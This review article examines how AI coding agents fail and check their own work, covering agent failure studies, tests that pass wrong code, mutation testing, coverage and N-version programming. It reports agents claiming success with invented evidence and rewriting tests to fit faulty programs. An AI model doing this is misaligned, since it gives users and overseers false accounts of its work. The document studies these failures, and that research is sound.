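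*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what agents do next. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks; 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs used three harnesses and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so they describe the agents of 2025 better than those of today. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on where each run went wrong, and human annotators checked the notes against the full trajectory and made the final decision on every label.

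Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign that something was wrong typically appeared around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. It saw no error until step 23, when it tried to save its work and got the message "not a git repository".

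A separate model reading the agent's work would often miss such errors too. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 partial records of agent runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point after which the agent never recovered. It identified only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point, and 28.8% when it also received the task's main requirements.

Visible signs of error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Among runs with such signs, the agent acted on at least one while it could still recover in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Part of this gap is probably built into the comparison, because the first sign came too late in many failed runs and a response to a late sign doesn't count. The gap therefore probably overstates how much ignoring errors contributes to failure.

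For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues also recorded what took up most of the steps after recovery became impossible. They could identify that point only in hindsight, as the step after which the agent never got back on course.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
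| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most effort when they repaired the wrong problem. They knew that something was wrong and often made sensible changes, but they had misjudged the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, describes a similar pattern. In 34 of those runs, an agent responded to trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. This is less surprising because a run with a fully successful response would probably not be in a sample of failures. More usefully, Wang and colleagues found that a new plan typically changed the agent's next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the trouble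 returned.

Agents claimed success with invented evidence in 26% of failed runs. The table's figure of 15% is lower because it covers only runs in which inventing evidence was the agent's main activity after the point of no return. In 41% of the runs with invented evidence, the agent also did other unproductive things, such as repeating a failed approach.

In 84% of cases, agents began inventing evidence at or after the point of no return, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that failure leads to invention rather than the reverse. The timing supports this less than it seems to, because an agent that fakes a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one, so the invention could itself have made recovery impossible. Either way, agents were most likely to invent a success when the work could no longer be saved, which is when a user most needs an accurate report.

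Useless checks were the most common behaviour, and some of them gave accurate results. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location and set rules for who could use it. Its first command failed because sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to use that location and built the folder in its own home directory instead. It then listed the access rules on the misplaced folder and found that they were all correct.

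## Why do an agent's tests pass when the work is wrong?

The agent that built its shared folder in the wrong place tested the access rules correctly, but on the wrong folder. When an agent's tests pass wrong work, it is usually because they try only easy cases or check properties that right and wrong work share. Less often, the agent repeats its mistake in the test. These errors are the hardest to catch, because more tests based on the same mistake will also pass.

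### The finite-element study

The most detailed evidence comes from engineering software. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted as finished a finite-element program that then failed an independent evaluation. Finite-element programs predict how an object such as a metal plate behaves under load by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations that connect them. A program with an error in those equations can still run normally and give a believable answer.

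Six models each attempted 17 tasks five times in each of two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues built for the study, lets an agent only run Python code and submit its program. Its prompt instructs the agent to write and run tests, and the harness accepts a submission only if the last code the agent ran finished without an error. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, also offers a command line, file editing, a web browser and subagents, and lets the agent decide when to finish. Of the 1,020 runs, 677 produced a correct program and 94 ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent had used up its budget. The other 249 runs, about 27% of those that ended in a submission, produced a wrong program.

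To find out why the agents' tests missed these errors, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 failed runs and defined six kinds of verification failure. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then acted as judges, each labelling all 249 runs separately. Each judge saw the task, the trajectory, the submitted program, a correct program and the evaluation results. A judge could give a run several labels, but had to ignore any weakness the agent had fixed before submitting. All three judges chose identical labels for 104 runs. For the other 145, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the evidence and the judges' reasons and made the final decision, with instructions not to simply follow the majority.

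| What went wrong | Runs | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on general consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% |
| The test and the program shared an error | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| The assertions were too loose to fail | 11 | 4.4% |

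The judges also had a label for runs with no checks at all, and they never needed it.

### Tests that a wrong program can pass

In one run with poor test coverage, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to calculate how a solid object moves over time under a load. It tested the program only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, and the program failed when the evaluation used a distorted shape. On an aligned cube, the terms that account for slanted edges are zero, so an error in them doesn't affect the result. The task allowed any coordinates, so a distorted shape was an obvious case to test.

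GLM-5.2 failed the same task on the same distorted shape after relying on general consistency checks. It had confirmed that its stiffness matrix, the table of numbers describing how the object resists being deformed, was symmetric, that moving the whole object without bending it produced no internal force, and that a scaling factor was right for a cube. Every correct program passes these checks, but so do many wrong ones. If a program made every part of an object twice as stiff as it should be, every number in the matrix would double. The matrix would still be symmetric and the internal force in the second check would still be zero, but the object would bend only half as far as it should under a steady load.

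Agents rely on similar checks outside engineering. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) describes a forecasting task in which the average error had to stay below a stated limit. The agent correctly reported "2,400 rows, no nulls, sensible levels" but never calculated the error, which was over the limit.

Hamdi and colleagues' judges gave 137 runs both of these labels and 220 runs (88%) at least one. The coverage label partly reflects hindsight, because the judges knew which case each program had failed, and any program that passes its own tests but fails an evaluation must have tests that missed something. The label is more informative when the agent could have foreseen the missing case, as with the distorted shape.

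A test can run the right case and still be useless if its assertion, the condition that must be true for the test to pass, is too loose. This was rare. Because computers round numbers, an assertion about a numerical result usually accepts any answer within a set tolerance of the expected one. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance larger than the distance it expected a point to move under load, so the test would have accepted a result of no movement at all.

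As an invented example, suppose the point should move 0.2 mm and the test accepts any answer within 1 mm of that. A program that always returns zero passes because it is only 0.2 mm off. A program that moves the point 1.2 mm, six times the correct distance, also passes, as does one that moves it 0.8 mm in the wrong direction. With a tolerance of 1% of the expected displacement, the test would accept only answers between 0.198 and 0.202 mm. GPT-5.6 Luna's program passed its tests but then failed all six of the evaluation's checks.

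A test with no tolerance can have the same weakness. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that applies a user's rules to incoming email. Its test used a case in which the function had already processed every message and so had nothing to do, and checked that the function returned zero. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with an instruction to return zero.

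### Changing the test or the program

Sometimes a test correctly fails, and the agent changes the test instead of the program. In a task about metal that deforms permanently, Kimi K3 had worked out the correct expected stress, but its program gave a different value. Kimi K3 then replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the program. The revised tests passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the evaluation's five checks.

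Changing a test can be the right fix, because agents write wrong tests too. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests before writing code. With all three models tested, agents solved more problems when they could revise their tests than when they had to keep the first version. In fewer than 10% of the failures, an agent had broken correct code to pass a wrong test or dropped a valid test to suit wrong code.

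An agent can also change the program after testing it. This happened in 15 finite-element runs, 10 of them with GPT-5.6 Luna. In one of Luna's runs, the program passed its tests, and Luna then changed how it added up permanent deformation. The submitted version produced a negative total, which is impossible because the total can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 runs used SimpleAgent, which checked that the last code had run without an error but not that the agent was submitting the version it had tested.

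### Do successful runs have the same weaknesses?

These percentages describe only the wrong submissions, and nobody labelled the 677 correct ones. If 73% of the correct runs had also tested too few cases, poor coverage would not explain why the wrong ones failed. Each wrong run also has about two labels on average, so a label's share does not show how many failures would disappear if agents stopped making that mistake.

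Two of the 17 tasks account for 114 of the 343 runs that did not produce a correct program, by a count from the published results. Both tasks required the agent to work out formulas for the same unusual triangular element. They may have raised the share of general consistency checks, since an agent that is unsure of a formula has few exact values to test it against.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Before the fourth model was used, the three judges' agreement was 0.61 on poor coverage and 0.67 on reliance on general checks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more, at 0.88, on whether the agent had changed the program after its last test.

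Other researchers' comparisons of right and wrong work suggest that coverage matters somewhat. In Wang and colleagues' *FeatureArc* experiment, agents' work passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages where the agents' own checks covered every requirement, compared with 42.1% where they covered only some. The gap was about as large between agents working on the same stage of the same task (50.4% and 38.5%). But agents that test more thoroughly may also be better programmers, which could explain part of the difference.

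Whether an agent ran a check at all is much less informative. Park, an employee of Turing, which sells training data to AI developers, analysed 3,600 runs on 45 difficult command-line tasks. Agents ran a validation command in 76.4% of successful runs and 76.8% of failed ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents long series of programming requests and likewise found that the chance of a hidden mistake barely fell when agents tested their own work.

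In other kinds of work, the main weakness may be incorrect checks rather than poor coverage. *TestPrism* (2026) classifies 286 failed attempts by models to write tests. In half of them, the tests ran the relevant behaviour but checked it incorrectly. Another 34.6% missed cases, and the remaining 15.4% had errors in running the tests. These categories do not overlap, unlike the finite-element labels. They also cover more than tests that accept faulty code, because a test can fail this benchmark by rejecting correct code.

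### When the test repeats the program's mistake

In another task about permanently deforming metal, Kimi K3 misread one of the material's parameters and used the misreading in both the program and its tests' expected results, so the tests passed. The program failed four of the evaluation's five checks.

A made-up version of such a task shows why these tests can't help. A metal bar stretched slightly springs back. Above a certain stress it also stretches permanently, and the stress keeps rising as it does so. Here, permanent stretching begins at 200 megapascals (a unit of stress), the bar's elastic stiffness is 200,000 megapascals, and the task gives a "hardening" parameter of 50,000 megapascals. The program has to find the stress, s, when the bar has been stretched by 0.2%.

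The task defines hardening as the rise in stress per unit of permanent stretch. The total stretch is the part that springs back plus the permanent part:

s/200,000 + (s − 200)/50,000 = 0.002, so s = 240

Suppose the agent takes hardening to mean the rise in stress per unit of total stretch. Permanent stretching begins when the bar is 0.1% longer (200/200,000), so the agent calculates

s = 200 + 50,000 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 250

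The agent writes its program based on this reading, then uses the same reading to work out the test's expected result by hand, and gets 250 again. The two numbers agree exactly, so a stricter tolerance would make no difference. Testing the bar at other lengths wouldn't help either, because the agent would calculate each expected result in the same wrong way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. Shared errors like this were one reason Hamdi and colleagues then tried giving the testing to a second agent.

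An agent that writes tests after its code can also repeat a mistake from the code in the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models and a set of faulty programs for short tasks. The models wrote tests either in the same conversation in which the faulty program had appeared or in a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

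The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, while those written from the description alone detected 25%. Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had removed the faults that were easy to expose. The researchers suspect that seeing the code led the models to write the wrong expected results into their tests. Coverage does not explain the gap, since both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the code's lines on average for every model. In a related experiment, giving a model the task description along with the faulty code, rather than the code alone, raised detection by only 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code.

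*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. When models saw buggy code while writing tests, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. The models also wrote many more tests that passed when the code behaved incorrectly than when they saw the corrected code.

### Why is a misread task the hardest case?

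An agent can avoid copying its code's mistakes into its tests by writing the tests first, but it can still misread the task. If it does, the tests will check for the wrong behavior, and a program with that behavior will pass them all, however many the agent writes.

Good programming makes a misreading harder to notice. Park points out that an agent can notice an ordinary bug because the program doesn't do what the agent intended. When the agent has misread the task, the program does what the agent intended, so no failure prompts the agent to reread the task.

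The misreading also affects which cases seem to the agent worth testing. In one of Park's examples, a program split its work into chunks, and its output had to be the same however it distributed them. The agent ran the program 100 times, got identical output each time and reported that it had passed, but every run had distributed the chunks the same way. In another task, the agent had to build a database that keeps several copies of its data and records each deletion so that an out-of-date copy can't bring a deleted entry back. The agent reported that all 14 of its tests had passed, five times in a row, but none of them included a copy that had missed a deletion. The program never used the deletion records, and a deleted entry came back.

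Even when Yu and colleagues' agents wrote the tests first, most of their failures were programs that passed the agents' own tests but failed the project's tests. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' incomplete understanding of the task. Agents are also unreliable at reviewing finished programs. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether an implementation was correct, the agents were right only 53% of the time.

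### How often do agents misread the task?

Misreadings seem to contribute to roughly a third of failures on hard programming tasks, though researchers count them in different ways. Park attributes 38.4% of 2,980 failures to them, and in 65% of those the agent claimed success after its own check had passed. In one clinical-data task, for example, the agent applied the right rule to the wrong group of patients, then checked the output against its own reading of the rule. The 38.4% figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because Park classified failures by the trap that reviewers had identified in each task beforehand. All 1,143 misreadings came from 18 of the 45 tasks.

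In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues looked for misreadings among stages where the agent seemed to have tested properly. In 239 failed stages, the agent's checks covered every requirement, its last test passed, and it had not failed the stage before. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, but that category doesn't separate misreadings from ordinary mistakes. One of the researchers also examined the first hidden test to fail in each of 60 such stages and found that the agent had the information it needed in all of them. In 46, the specifications stated or implied what the program should have done, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

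The best evidence comes from agents' written reasoning. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 attempts by four models at tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted the agents' claims about the task and then, in separate runs, looked for evidence for or against each one. The agents were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about what the task required, 13.5% of their claims about how the existing code worked, and 14.7% of their claims about how a fix would work.

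Mistakes about requirements led to more defects than these rates suggest. The researchers manually traced the defects in 188 failed attempts back through the agents' reasoning and found 182 wrong claims that had led to them. A third of those claims (61) were about requirements. The 61 claims contributed to at most 61 of the 188 failures (32%), and to fewer if some attempts contained more than one of them. Some defects left no trace in the reasoning, so the method may have missed some misreadings. SWE-bench Pro also describes the required behaviour in detail, so agents may misread a short request from a colleague more often.

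In most of the mistakes about requirements, the agent applied the right rule to too many or too few cases. One task was to reserve certain labels on a web forum for privileged users. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash considered whether capitalization should matter and chose to match labels exactly ("Probably exact"). But the forum's existing code converts every label to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved label "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

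The agents could usually fix such defects once they knew about the mistake. The researchers replayed each failed attempt up to just before submission and sent the agent a message correcting one wrong claim. Across all kinds of wrong claim, the agent fixed the resulting defect in 89% of replays, typically by changing about 13 lines.

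## How do software engineers judge whether a test is any good?

Those agents could fix their defects because researchers told them which claim was wrong. Tests based on the same claim could not have revealed the error. Programmers had this problem long before language models wrote code. They judge a test by where its expected result comes from and by whether it fails when someone deliberately adds a fault to the program. How much code the tests run is a more popular measure but a much weaker guide. Models vary widely in how well their tests meet these standards, and among 15 recent models, the best at programming ranked only eighth at writing tests.

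### Where does the right answer come from?

A test compares what a program does with what it should do, so somebody has to know what it should do. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that often nobody does. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to check whether its output is correct), or if working out the right answer would take an extraordinary amount of time.

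Course slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, list three kinds of non-testable program. Some calculate an answer that nobody knows yet, as most scientific software does. Others produce too much output to check in practice. In the third kind, the person checking the output misjudges it because they have misunderstood the program, much as an agent misjudges its own output after misreading its task.

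*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the ways around this problem. A formal specification can supply right answers, but few programs have one. A crash is wrong in almost any program, so a tester can look for crashes without knowing what the output should be. A tester can also compare the program with an older version or a separately written one, or check how its answers relate to each other. Nobody may know the shortest route for a van with 200 deliveries, but adding a stop should never make the shortest route shorter. Like the finite-element agents' consistency checks, this rule can expose a faulty program but can't show that a program is right.

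*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as fallible, since any oracle can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Engineers can measure the missed faults.

### Planting faults on purpose

In mutation testing, the tester first confirms that every test passes on the original program. A tool then makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different number or a reversed condition. The tool runs the tests on each mutant, and if at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. A surviving mutant usually represents a fault that the tests would not detect.

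Suppose a library charges 0.50 for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of 15:

```
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late > 30:
        return 15
    return days_late * 0.5
```

An agent writes two tests. One checks that the fee for a book 60 days late is 15, and the other checks that the fee for a book 0 days late is 0. Together, the tests run every line and take both branches. The table shows the results of running them on five mutants.

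| Change | Fine for 60 days | Fine for 0 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 15` becomes `return 16` | 16 | 0 | Killed |
| `> 30` becomes `< 30` | 30 | 15 | Killed |
| `> 30` becomes `> 40` | 15 | 0 | Survives |
| `* 0.5` becomes `* 0.6` | 15 | 0 | Survives |
| `> 30` becomes `>= 30` | 15 | 0 | Survives |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, because at 30 days both lines of the program give a fine of 15. No test can kill such an "equivalent" mutant, so the formula leaves it out:

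mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here the score is 2/(5 − 1), or 50%. Two more tests, one for 35 days and one for 10 days, would kill the other two mutants and raise the score to 100%.

Equivalent mutants are the main practical difficulty. No program can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent, so a person has to inspect the surviving mutants, which is slow and error-prone. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used the common shortcut of treating a mutant as equivalent if the developers' complete set of tests failed to kill it. This put the share of equivalent mutants at 35% in one program and 0.4% in another. They acknowledge that the method tends to overestimate the share, since some of those mutants are faults that the developers' tests missed.

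Another worry is that real bugs may not look like small mechanical changes. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang and Deng, 2024) found that mutants written by language models behaved more like real bugs than those made by fixed rules. The models' mutants led to the detection of 76% of real bugs, compared with 44% for the rule-based ones. However, the models produced more mutants that wouldn't compile, duplicated another mutant or behaved the same as the original code.

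Even a perfect mutation score doesn't show that the original program is right. If the library's maximum fine is really 10 and the agent misread it as 15, the agent's four tests will still kill all four mutants that can be killed, because they detect departures from the program as written, even though it is wrong. A test that checked for the correct maximum would fail on the original program. Mutation testing can't begin until every test passes, so a tester would have to discard the test that had found the bug.

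### Is code coverage a good guide?

Coverage is quicker to measure. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches that they take. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. But tests with high coverage can still miss faults, because running a faulty line reveals nothing unless the test checks a result that the fault changes. The library tests had full coverage but missed half of the detectable faults. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports cases in which tests with 100% coverage had a mutation score of only 4%.

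Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how closely coverage correlates with fault detection in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program, they drew random sets of tests from those its developers had written, with 1,000 sets of each size, such as 3, 10, 30 or 100 tests. They then measured the coverage of each of the 31,000 sets and the share of mutants it killed.

Before controlling for the number of tests, coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the share of mutants killed. Among test sets of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate, which on the study's scale means below 0.7. A larger set runs more code and has more chances to catch a fault, so size accounts for much of the overall correlation. Stricter forms of coverage did not predict the share of mutants killed any better.

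Other researchers dispute this. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared about 200 projects instead of many sets of tests for one program. Coverage predicted the share of mutants killed, and statement coverage predicted it best. Taking the number of tests into account did not improve the prediction, but Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that coverage and size rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers shouldn't hold size constant at all.

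The best evidence on tests written by models comes from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They used real bugs in 318 Java functions, each with a faulty and a corrected version. Eleven models, two of them in two settings each, wrote over 100,000 tests. The model received the corrected function in half of the cases and the faulty one in the other half. A set of tests detected a bug if at least one test failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one.

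When the models saw correct code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Mutation scores correlated with bug detection equally strongly. These correlations rest on only 13 data points, but Zhao and colleagues found that they mostly held up with the number of tests fixed. But among tests written by a single model, the correlation between coverage and bugs detected was typically below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help someone choose a model to write tests, but it was little help in deciding which of that model's tests to trust.

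When the models saw faulty code, coverage was a poor guide to test quality in every comparison. One faulty function was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it reported them as different whenever the program stored them in different formats. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "abc" in one format to differ from "abc" in the other. When the same model saw the corrected version, it wrote a test requiring them to be equal. Both tests run the function, but the first passes only if the bug is present.

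An agent checking code it has just written may well be in this second situation, since it doesn't know whether the code is right. It can still use coverage to find code that its tests never reach, and benchmark writers can do the same. The *SWE-ABS* project looked for untested code in a popular bug-fixing benchmark, wrote stricter tests, and found that one in five AI-written solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong.

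### Do independent programs make independent mistakes?

If nobody knows the right answer, a tester can have two people write the program separately and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, the tester assumes that both programs are right. N-version programming uses the same idea to protect a system while it is running. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

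All this depends on separate programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been run on several million.

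Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On some tests, eight programs failed at once. If failures were independent, the chance of seeing that in a million tests would have been less than one in ten billion, even at the highest failure rates the published ranges allow.

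Students working independently can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. In an invented example, 1% of inputs are hard, and every program has a 50% chance of failing on each of them and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs will both fail on 0.25% of inputs (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 100 times the 0.0025% (0.005 × 0.005) expected if their failures were unrelated. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

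Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Some caution about the result is reasonable. The experiment covered a single problem, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem. Most of the programmers also had only a few months of work experience, but their programs were reliable enough to make inexperience an unconvincing explanation for the result.

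The experiment undermines the practice of multiplying failure rates together to claim very high reliability, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. If one program out of three fails, the other two can still outvote it. Two programs that failed on the same test also didn't necessarily give the same wrong output, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong. When the outputs differed, comparing them would have revealed an error.

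Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions of a program fail independently when the system must almost never fail. Running one copy of a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. The argument is relevant again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes.

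### How much is a second opinion worth?

A test is a second opinion on the program, and the same reasoning shows how much a shared mistake costs. Let s be the share of wrong programs for which the tester makes the same mistake as the programmer, and so expects the wrong result. The tests catch none of these. Let t be the share of the remaining wrong programs that the tests catch. The detection rate is then

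d = (1 − s) × t

Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, the tests never reject a correct program, and they catch 80% of the wrong programs whose mistakes the tester doesn't share (t = 80%). If the tester shares none of the mistakes, the tests catch 16 wrong programs and miss four. If the tester shares half of the mistakes, the tests catch eight and miss 12. Pass reliability, the share of passing programs that are correct, falls from 95% (80 of 84) to 87% (80 of 92).

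Adding testers helps only with the mistakes they don't share. If n testers all make the same shared mistakes but otherwise work independently, the share of wrong programs that gets past all of them is

s + (1 − s) × (1 − t)ⁿ

The second part shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first part stays the same. With three testers who share none of the programmer's mistakes, fewer than 1% of the wrong programs get through. With three testers who all share the same half of the programmer's mistakes, just over 50% get through, and using a hundred such testers would barely lower that figure. To catch those programs, the tester needs to get the right answer from a different source, such as a measurement or a hand calculation by someone who has read the specification afresh.

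Nobody has measured s directly for AI agents. The finite-element study found a shared error in 28.5% of its wrong submissions, but that figure excludes errors that the agents caught with their tests and fixed, so the share among all errors is probably lower.

### How good are the tests that models write?

Hamdi and colleagues also measured test writing as a separate skill. Fifteen models wrote tests for the 17 finite-element tasks, five times each, without being able to run any code. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty program the researchers had prepared for it, so a test that accepted or rejected everything would fail. This resembles mutation testing, except that the researchers supplied a program they knew to be correct.

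The table compares seven of the models on this measure and on writing the programs themselves, also in one attempt and without running anything.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
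| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer but came eighth at testing, while GPT-5.6 Luna came third at testing despite writing far fewer correct programs. Across all 15 models, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.46, calculated from the published results, so better programmers tended to be better testers, with many exceptions. Comparing models on the same score makes more sense than comparing one model's two scores, because a program must be right on every input, whereas each successful test earns partial credit.

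The gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra comes almost entirely from seven tasks. Three involve bending a thin plate, three involve materials that can separate along a joint, and one involves a moving solid. On those tasks, Fable wrote a correct program in 30 of 35 attempts, but only about 7% of its tests succeeded, compared with 82% of Astra's. On the other ten tasks, 80% of Fable's tests succeeded, compared with 83% of Astra's.

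Something about the plate tests in particular seems to have been difficult for most models. The three OpenAI models scored between 45% and 75% on each of them, and no other model scored above 15%. The scores don't show whether the unsuccessful tests rejected the correct program or accepted a faulty one.

Models can also write good tests for a program they can't write. One task asked for the formulas of the unusual triangular element that caused many of the agents' failures. The models got the program right in only four of 75 attempts. But every test that seven of the models wrote for it succeeded, even though five of those seven never produced a correct program. This is probably because a tester can check properties that the right formulas must have without working out the formulas.

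But the researchers chose the faulty programs in this exercise, while an agent has to catch its own mistakes. Claude Opus 5 was one of the seven models with a perfect testing score on that element, but when it worked as an agent, free to run its tests and revise its code, it produced the correct formulas in two of ten runs.

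## Do agents get better results when told to verify?

An agent that can write good tests may still deliver faulty work, so users often tell it to test more. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes instructions given at the start of a run from requests to check the work when the agent tries to finish. Most experiments have tested instructions given at the start.

Telling agents to verify their work changes how they check it, but usually has little effect on how many tasks they solve, probably because they already check without being told. It can also make runs much more expensive. Checks helped more when they compared the agent's work with outside records before the agent relied on that work.

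### Telling agents to write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In the first 3,000 runs, six models each attempted every task in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the agent only a command line. Its standard instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the agent decide when and how.

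| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest tasks, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that writing tests did harm. Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names mark them as tests, so GPT-5.2 may still have tested its work by running existing tests or typing short checks into the command line.

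Much of the code in these files didn't test anything by itself. The files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and only 8,796 assertions, which fail automatically if a value is wrong. These counts exclude GPT-5.2, which wrote too few files to compare. When a value is only printed, the agent has to judge whether it is right. Printing can help an agent understand a program, but Kraishan's agents often overlooked wrong values that looked normal.

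Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models and ran them on the same 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any, and removed the standard recommendation to test. In the table, the 95% interval is the range of changes in the success rate that fits the data reasonably well. Input tokens are the word fragments the model reads, and providers charge for them.

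| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Solved, out of 500 | 95% interval, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

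When told to write tests, Gemini started doing so in only 36.8% of tasks because it had already been writing them in most tasks. Of the 190 tasks where it hadn't, it started in 184.

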